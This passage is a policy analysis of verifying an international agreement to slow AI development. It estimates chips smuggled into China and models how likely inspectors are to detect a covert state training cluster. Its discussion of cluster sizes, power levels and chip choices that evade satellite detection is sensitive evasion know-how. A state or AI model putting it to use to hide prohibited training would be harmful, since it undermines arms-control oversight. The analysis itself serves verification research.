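The first estimate starts from allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling that becomes public, which it puts between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. Nobody can observe this share directly, so Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 160,000 H100e of the alleged total did reach China, the true total would be 640,000 at a 25% share, 200,000 at 80%, and 1.6 million at 10%.

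Two unproven cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported about 111,000 H100e more than Nvidia found in its data centers. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

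The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that these sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which would raise the total in this example to about 146,000.

The evidence on departing chips gives a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents, and the market evidence gives 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two, giving more weight to the first, and estimated 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

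Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made one for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
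| H100e smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's figures for computing power are about 50% higher, partly because it counts more chips and partly because it assumes more of them were newer, faster models. The three estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for its market estimate. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) warns that existing laws make detailed data hard to collect.

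### Legal imports and US export permissions

The United States has required export licenses for the fastest AI chips since 2022 and has denied them by default for China, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia responded with the H20, a slower chip that complied with the rules. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before Washington restricted them too, in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then limited imports. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, put pending Chinese orders in 2025 at more than 1.3 million H20s.

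The H20s that China had bought by April 2025 equal only about 220,000 H100e. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed, so a state would need more than 130,000 H20s to replace 20,000 H100s. An Ascend 910C is about five times as fast as an H20 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a covert project would have little reason to choose H20s.

The H200 is a much better training chip, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. President Trump agreed on 8 December 2025 to let China buy it, according to The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*, and a January 2026 Commerce Department rule allows case-by-case approval. US policy still barred China from buying B200s and B300s in June 2026, according to David Feith's testimony that month. The Blaze also reports that newer guidance requires licenses for foreign subsidiaries of companies from countries under a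 US arms embargo, but these subsidiaries don't have to return chips they bought earlier.

Nvidia was still the largest supplier of AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 units by IDC's count. These would equal about 100,000 H100e if all were H20s and 678,000 if all were H200s. IFP argues that US sales add to China's computing power without replacing domestic chips, because Beijing will keep up demand for its own. If so, each approved sale gives a state more chips to choose from but also leaves a record abroad.

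### Counting Nvidia chips

Nvidia and the companies that build servers from its chips keep records of their customers, many of them outside China. Inspectors could compare the number of chips each buyer received with the number at its sites. In the Megaspeed case, Bloomberg reported imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia had located about 86,000. Investigators can tell from this comparison that about 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, but not where they are.

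Public information links most AI chips to an owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites.

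Sales records are less useful for tracing smuggled chips because the last known buyer no longer has the chips. The seller's records still show that the chips exist, so inspectors could treat them as missing until someone declares them.

### Counting Chinese chips

The state under inspection may hold all the records for Chinese chips, because SMIC can make the dies, a Chinese company can package them and Huawei can sell the finished chips to a Chinese customer. Outsiders' estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips, too wide a range for them to tell how many chips are missing.

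Even full access to SMIC's wafer records would leave some uncertainty about the number of working chips, because that number also depends on yield. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If inspectors assumed that 38% of the dies worked when the true figure was 43%, they would miss about 140,000 chips. Those chips would equal roughly 70,000 H100e, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under three months at 30% utilization.

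However, few factories can make these chips, and an agreement could place inspectors in all of them. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) calls control of new chips easy for this reason and names SMIC as one of the factories. Inspectors could count dies as they leave the factory and follow them through packaging to a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

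Koopmanschap and Barten's case for tracking relies mainly on companies outside China, such as TSMC and the three big HBM makers. It applies to Huawei's older chips, many of which contain foreign parts. China's stockpile of foreign memory limits the country to about 1.6 million 910Cs, plus any made with smuggled memory. Foreign companies' records are much less useful for newer chips, because more than half of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 is in chips that need no foreign HBM.

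Records from Chinese memory makers could replace some of the foreign records. Each 950DT needs four stacks of HBM, so at a packaging yield of 80%, 240,000 finished chips would use 1.2 million stacks. If CXMT and other suppliers had delivered many more stacks than that, Huawei would have to explain the difference. This check is weaker for the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected output in 2026, because it probably uses no true HBM.

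Domestic chips are therefore easier to control once inspectors are in the factories, but chips made before then are harder to count. A state that expected an agreement could set chips aside during negotiations, and inspectors would have to reconstruct several years of production from the state's own records. Legally imported Nvidia chips are the easiest to count in either period. Smuggled ones are hard to locate, but inspectors can estimate their number from outside China.

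### The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden compute

*AI 2040* (2026), by the US nonprofit AI Futures Project, is a policy scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the agreement begins. Its median estimate of a covert project's computing power is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection.

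The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement and does so competently. An earlier start would give China more time to stockpile chips. After the agreement begins, both countries monitor the chip factories, which is meant to stop the stockpile from growing. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and may strongly suspect a violation, but never gets unambiguous evidence of one.

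The percentages are shares of a much larger world supply than today's. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that the scenario treats 2,800 H100e as 0.001% of the total, which makes the total 280 million. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The range of 0.1% to 1.4% is 280,000 to 3.9 million H100e in the scenario. With the 2025 supply it would be only 20,000 to 280,000, so the median of 1.5 million makes sense only for 2029.

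In the scenario, the two governments trace the remaining chips by first having companies that bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them. Within a year, every company with more than 2,800 H100e has accounted for its holdings. According to Hamamoto, about 1% of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had retired the chips. Half of these chips later turn up in data centers, and the governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the other half. Alexander says the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

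These thresholds would be too high for a strict limit on training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a company with 2,800 H100s could reach in about 10 days. The draft also requires declaring any cluster above 16 H100e.

If smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, the country had about 2 million H100e, a tenth of the world total. To hide 1% of the world's computing power, China would then have had to hide 10% of its own.

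### Criticism of the estimate

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the claim that the plan works without trust, because each side still has to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. Friedman notes that the plan seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's computing power and that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. The objection is strongest for domestic chips made before the agreement, because there may be no foreign records to check the declaration against.

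Other critics doubt that computing power is the right measure. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asks whether a covert project could make up for its small stock of chips by inventing a more efficient, brain-like design. The Plan A team replies that such leaps have been rare, especially at computing levels far below those of the leading companies. In the same discussion, a covert project is estimated to have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the agreement, and a 10% chance of reaching AI at the level of top human experts by 2040 without being detected.

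The project's team has said its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. A hidden share of chips that looks harmless in 2029 might be enough for dangerous AI a few years later.

### Hidden compute in Ascend chips

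The table converts the estimate into Huawei chips at their rated speeds. It also includes the 500,000 H100e that the covert project has in one branch of the scenario. The last column compares each amount with the 1.1 million H100e that all Chinese companies are likely to make in 2026.

| Hidden stock | H100e | 910Cs | 950DTs (36 cores) | 960DTs | Years of China's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
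| Low end, 0.1% | 280,000 | 350,000 | 540,000 | 280,000 | 0.25 |
| Scenario's covert project | 500,000 | 630,000 | 960,000 | 500,000 | 0.45 |
| Median | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 2.9 million | 1.5 million | 1.4 |
| High end, 1.4% | 3.9 million | 5 million | 7.5 million | 3.9 million | 3.5 |

Huawei will have made only about 1 million 910Cs by the end of 2026, too few to supply the median stock. Even 1.9 million 910Cs would train about half as fast as 1.5 million H100s running in FP8, because the 910C has to train at 16-bit precision.

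Newer chips wouldn't be enough either if the state had only a year to divert them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM, and the median stock is 1.5 times that. To reach it, the state would have to add Nvidia chips, start earlier or have a much larger domestic industry. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, and the median stock would be 8% to 13% of that year's output.

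If a state set aside 5% of China's 2026 AI chip output in the form of 910Cs, it would have about 70,000 of them and could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 71 days at 30% utilization, before losses from failures. With 20,000 smuggled B200s in FP8, it could finish in 37 days. Inspectors who assume that a covert run has to use Chinese chips could therefore overestimate how long they have to find it.

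## Whether a slower run gives inspectors more time

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 101 days longer on 20,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs than on 20,000 H100s, and inspectors could spend those days searching. If their chance of success were the same every day, the longer run would make them at most 1.7 times as likely to find the cluster before training ended. But nobody knows the daily chance, and the limited evidence suggests that the size of the site matters more than the length of the run. The extra days help most if governments need months to act on a discovery.

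### A constant chance of discovery

In the simplest model, inspectors have the same small chance of finding the cluster on every day of the run. The probability that they find it before the run ends is

**probability of discovery = 1 − e^(−rate × days)**

where the rate is one divided by the average number of days until discovery. If discovery takes a year on average, the rate is 1/365. For the 247-day run on 910Cs, rate × days is 0.68. Since e^(−0.68) is about 0.51, the cluster has a 51% chance of staying hidden and inspectors have a 49% chance of finding it.

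The one-year average is arbitrary, so the next table also shows a shorter and a longer average. All these figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Each row describes a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 20,000 chips.

| Chip and format | Days | Average of 100 days to discovery | Average of 1 year | Average of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, FP8 | 37 | 31% | 10% | 2% |
| H100, BF16 | 146 | 77% | 33% | 8% |
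| Ascend 950DT, FP8 | 187 | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| Ascend 910C, BF16 | 247 | 92% | 49% | 13% |
| Ascend 910B (fastest version), BF16 | 482 | 99% | 73% | 23% |

Slower chips make little difference if inspectors are very good at finding clusters, since they would probably find the H100s too, or very bad at it, since they would probably miss both clusters. The gap in the chance of detection between the H100 and the 910C peaks at only 19 percentage points, when discovery takes 192 days on average. Between the B300 and the 910C, the gap can reach 61 points.

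A slower run also leaves more time after a discovery. If inspectors take a year on average to find a cluster, those who find the 910C cluster during the run do so with an average of 137 days left, compared with 78 days for the H100s and 19 for the B300s.

These comparisons assume that the state has to use the slower chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a state planning to cheat would choose the route least likely to get it caught, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If a state could gather enough smuggled B300s without being noticed, the run would take 37 days instead of 247, and inspectors would have less time to detect it.

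The delay is also small compared with what some researchers want from verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that verification should make violations many times harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A run on 910Cs takes 1.7 times as long as on H100s and 6.7 times as long as on B300s. Scher and Thiergart add that weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

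### Adding chips to finish sooner

A state with enough 910Cs could use 34,000 of them and finish in 146 days, as fast as with 20,000 H100s. Whether this lowers its risk of detection depends on how much easier a larger cluster is to find. The table compares three ways the detection rate could change with cluster size, assuming inspectors need a year on average to find a cluster of 20,000 chips.

| How the discovery rate changes with the number of chips | 10,000 910Cs, 494 days | 20,000 910Cs, 247 days | 34,000 910Cs, 146 days |
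|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 74% | 49% | 33% |
| Rises with the square root | 62% | 49% | 41% |
| Rises in proportion | 49% | 49% | 49% |

If the detection rate rises in proportion to the number of chips, the risk of detection depends only on total chip-days. The larger cluster is 1.7 times as likely to be found on any given day, but its run is 1.7 times shorter, so the risk stays at 49%. If the rate rises with the square root of the number of chips, the larger cluster is only 1.3 times as likely to be found each day, and the risk falls to 41%.

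Hardware failures make adding chips less attractive. At Meta's failure rate, the state would need about 43,000 910Cs instead of 34,000. With a proportional rate, the risk would then be 58%.

**Informants.** If every insider has the same small chance of exposing the project each day, the discovery rate is proportional to the number of insiders. A larger cluster needs more technicians, but not necessarily more researchers. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper and 168 on the paper for Kimi K2, another large Chinese model. Suppose a project has 200 researchers and one technician for every 200 chips (an invented figure). Going from 20,000 to 34,000 chips would raise the number of insiders by 23%, from 300 to 370. That is close to the 30% increase under the square-root assumption.

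In the same example, a one-year average means that each of the 300 insiders has about a 0.3% chance per year of exposing the project. The actual chance could be higher or lower, depending on the country, the secrecy of the project and what happens to people who talk. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to raise the chance by offering informants and their families asylum and treating retaliation against them as a violation.

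There is good precedent for relying on informants. The US National Academies judged that human sources are the surest way to find a secret store of nuclear weapons or material. Even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors, and the Soviet Union learned many technical details of the Manhattan Project from people connected with the American nuclear program. But the National Academies also note that the United States apparently kept some other major programs secret. These cases show that informants can expose a well-guarded project, but not how often they do.

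The number of sites matters as well as the number of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a run spread over many small sites would need technicians to visit each one, and that the state could never be sure every technician would stay silent. If inspectors took four years on average to find each of four sites, and the sites were equally likely to be found, they would find the first one after a year on average. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret, but it is defending its own proposal and gives no probability.

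**Power use.** Large, steady electricity use stands out more when few other customers use as much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts (MW) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 10 MW data center therefore has roughly 8 to 90 times fewer others to blend in with than a 0.1 MW one. If inspectors worked through a list of candidates at a steady pace, this hundredfold increase in power would make the discovery rate about 8 to 90 times higher. The square-root assumption predicts a factor of 10 and the proportional assumption predicts 100, so the power evidence falls roughly between them.

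That comparison leaves out other customers with steady demand, such as aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Inspectors can use power records to list suspicious sites, but not to confirm that a site is an AI cluster. They also need help from the utilities, which a cheating state may not allow.

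Analysts recognise a data center in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment, which looks much the same on day 200 of a run as on day 20. Neither a constant detection rate nor a smoothly rising one therefore fits this method well. Further images of the finished site add little if analysts can't recognise it in the first good one, and if they can, they may find it while it is still under construction. A longer run thus adds less to the chance of detection than the formula implies, while a larger site can add much more.

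### Published estimates of detection by size

The measured evidence on detection comes from one small test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognises data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 10,000 H100e uses about 10 MW.

The four data centers that the classifier missed used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test gives no information about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition could begin to fail anywhere in that range. The classifier was also tested on existing data centers that nobody was known to be hiding. Searching a whole country is harder, because even a small share of false alarms among ordinary buildings would give inspectors a long list to check. The test also doesn't measure how long a search takes, which the formula requires.

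Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW figure with data on cooling. A 10 MW site usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings with up to about nine times that floor area have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket.

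Scher and Thiergart consider a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would use about 6 MW, or as much power as 5,500 American homes. In their judgment, a state that already had the chips could probably hide it, but Clymer's test didn't cover the range that includes 6 MW. They expect searches for data centers to work better if inspectors only need to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory.

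Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect governments to locate large data centers within "days or weeks" of an agreement, and they set a timetable for registering smaller ones. The table compares their views with those of Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size of cluster | Koopmanschap and Barten | Scher and colleagues | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | hard to conceal | easy to find | day 1 |
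| 10,000 H100e | mostly detectable if not deliberately hidden | probably fairly easy to find | day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | much harder to detect | unclear | day 10 |
| 100 H100e | no distinctive exterior | quite difficult to find below this size | day 100 |
| 16 H100e | not assessed | challenging | year 2 |

The timetable describes a round-up in which each government searches its own territory, orders owners to report their chips and examines sales records, and foreign inspectors check the results. A government hiding its own cluster would not help in this way, so the timetable shouldn't be used to estimate how quickly inspectors would find a covert run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their process may not be enough if a country undermines it.

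Koopmanschap and Barten also separate ordinary sites from deliberately hidden ones, and say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. But they note that their size estimate rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A large run on 910Cs would need a cluster big enough to detect, but a small run might not. At their rated 16-bit speed, 20,000 910Cs equal about 15,800 H100s. Even if they were as energy-efficient as H100s, their site would use about 16 MW, which is large enough for Clymer's classifier to recognise. Matching the training run for Grok 4 in 146 days, before losses from failures, would take 169,000 910Cs. That cluster would equal more than 130,000 H100s and be hard to hide. But 1,000 910Cs, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 49 days, equal only about 790 H100s.

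### Building and testing before the run

Inspectors can also find the project before the final run starts. The state first has to prepare a building, connect the power and cooling, install thousands of chips and get them working together. Construction workers and suppliers may notice, and satellites may photograph the cooling equipment as it arrives.

How long this would take for a hidden cluster is unknown. For illustration, suppose it takes a year, with the same one-year average to discovery throughout:

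| Chip | Chance of discovery during the run | Chance including a year of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 10% | 67% |
| H100 | 33% | 75% |
| Ascend 910C | 49% | 81% |

Counting a year of preparation raises the chance of discovery for every chip but narrows the differences between them. The 910C's disadvantage against the H100 falls from 16 percentage points to 6. If a year is a reasonable guess, inspectors would gain more from watching construction and deliveries than from the extra length of a run on Chinese chips.

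Chinese chips could also lengthen the preparation. Test runs would take longer, and the software might need years of work, as Meituan's did, although much of that work would not have to happen at a hidden site.

Inspectors benefit from the preparation time only if they are already looking. A state that built and tested its cluster before the agreement began would face only ordinary foreign intelligence while doing so. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect.

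### Confirming a discovery and responding

A training run can continue after a suspicious building is found, while inspectors confirm what is inside and governments decide what to do about it. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings, attribution and enforcement among the broader challenges for verification, though they think these may be manageable.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for some of the steps:

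1. A country that suspects a violation notifies the other country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation isn't satisfactory, the first country can ask the agreement's Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice.
3. If the council approves, the suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it.
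4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand that the country give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on the hardware.

The deadlines add up to six days, but the council has no deadline for its decisions. It also decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft lets countries act on their own when they have credible evidence, which would be faster but could start a wider conflict.

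Inspectors should be able to confirm a violation quickly once they are inside. Scher and colleagues expect the server racks and cooling equipment to make a data center obvious. Inspectors also wouldn't have to prove that the chips were training a forbidden model, because any undeclared cluster above 16 H100e would itself break the rules.

Getting inside could take much longer. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If intelligence agencies had narrowed the search to 20 sites, inspectors visiting them at an even pace would have a 68% chance of reaching the right one during the 247-day run and a 40% chance during the 146-day run. With 100 candidate sites, the chances would fall to 14% and 8%.

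The simple model can also include the time needed to respond. If a government needs 90 days to stop a run after finding it, a discovery in the last 90 days comes too late, because the state will finish training first and can copy the AI model elsewhere. The table shows the chance that inspectors find the cluster early enough, again assuming that discovery takes one year on average and that there is no preparation time.

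| Time needed to respond | 20,000 B300s (37 days) | 20,000 H100s (146 days) | 20,000 910Cs (247 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 33% | 49% |
| 6 days | 8% | 32% | 48% |
| 30 days | 2% | 27% | 45% |
| 90 days | 0% | 14% | 35% |
| 180 days | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The length of the run matters more when the response is slow. If the response is immediate, inspectors are 1.5 times as likely to catch the 910C run in time as the H100 run. If it takes 90 days, the ratio rises to 2.5, and if it takes 180 days, only the 910C run is long enough for inspectors to have any chance of catching it in time.

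Precedent suggests that six days would be unusually fast. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled their process, allows ten days just for the first explanation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons, but Iraq's failure to cooperate did not lead to a bombing campaign until 1998.

Faster Chinese chips will reduce the extra time that a slower run gives inspectors. The planned Ascend 960DT would cut the 247-day run to 96 days. If the response took 90 days, inspectors would have to find the cluster in the first six days.

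### Clusters that inspectors never find

The formula assumes that inspectors will find any cluster given enough time. But a longer run may not help them at all if the site looks like an ordinary building and nobody involved talks.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given cluster is impossible to find, and that otherwise inspectors take a year on average to find it. They would then have a 16% chance of finding the H100 cluster during its run and a 25% chance of finding the 910C cluster. The chance would never exceed 50%, however long the run lasted. Further time without a discovery would also become less reassuring, because if a cluster did exist, the probability that it was impossible to find would have risen from 50% to 73% after a year of unsuccessful searching.

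This objection matters most for runs close to the draft treaty's limit. If inspectors take a year on average to find a cluster of 20,000 chips, and the detection rate rises with the square root of the number of chips, they would have a 3% chance of finding 1,000 910Cs during their 49-day run. For 1,000 H100s, which need 29 days, the chance would be 2%. If the detection rate rises in proportion to the number of chips, both chances fall below 1%. Slower chips therefore barely help inspectors find a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, even if inspectors could eventually find any cluster.

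The objection is weaker for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, because the site would probably be large enough to recognise in satellite images. A run of that size would also involve more people. Informants can expose a site that satellites miss, and a longer project gives them more time to do so.

### Rates without data

A more basic problem is that every percentage from the model depends on a guessed rate of discovery. Raising the average time to discovery from 100 days to five years lowers the 910C result from 92% to 13%, a much larger difference than the one between the chips.

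Writing the guess as a formula doesn't make it more reliable. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the chance of detecting a secret nuclear program with an equation that has two adjustable parameters. The paper bases one on the International Atomic Energy Agency's target of a roughly 90% chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material, not on a measured success rate. The other is meant to make the chance of detection 50% when the paper's index of the technological balance is 0.5, but the published equation gives 55% at that point.

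If inspectors have the same constant daily chance of finding either cluster, they are more likely to find the 910Cs than the H100s at some point during the run. Whatever that daily chance is, they are at most 1.7 times as likely to find the 910Cs, and the difference is at most 19 percentage points. These limits don't apply if governments need a long time to respond.

Researchers could narrow the range of plausible discovery rates without waiting for an agreement. They could test satellite classifiers on data centers between 3 and 10 MW, a gap in the public evidence. They could also measure how long outsiders took, from the start of construction, to identify data centers that companies never announced. Those sites would be easier to find than a state's hidden cluster, so the results would give an upper limit on the discovery rate.
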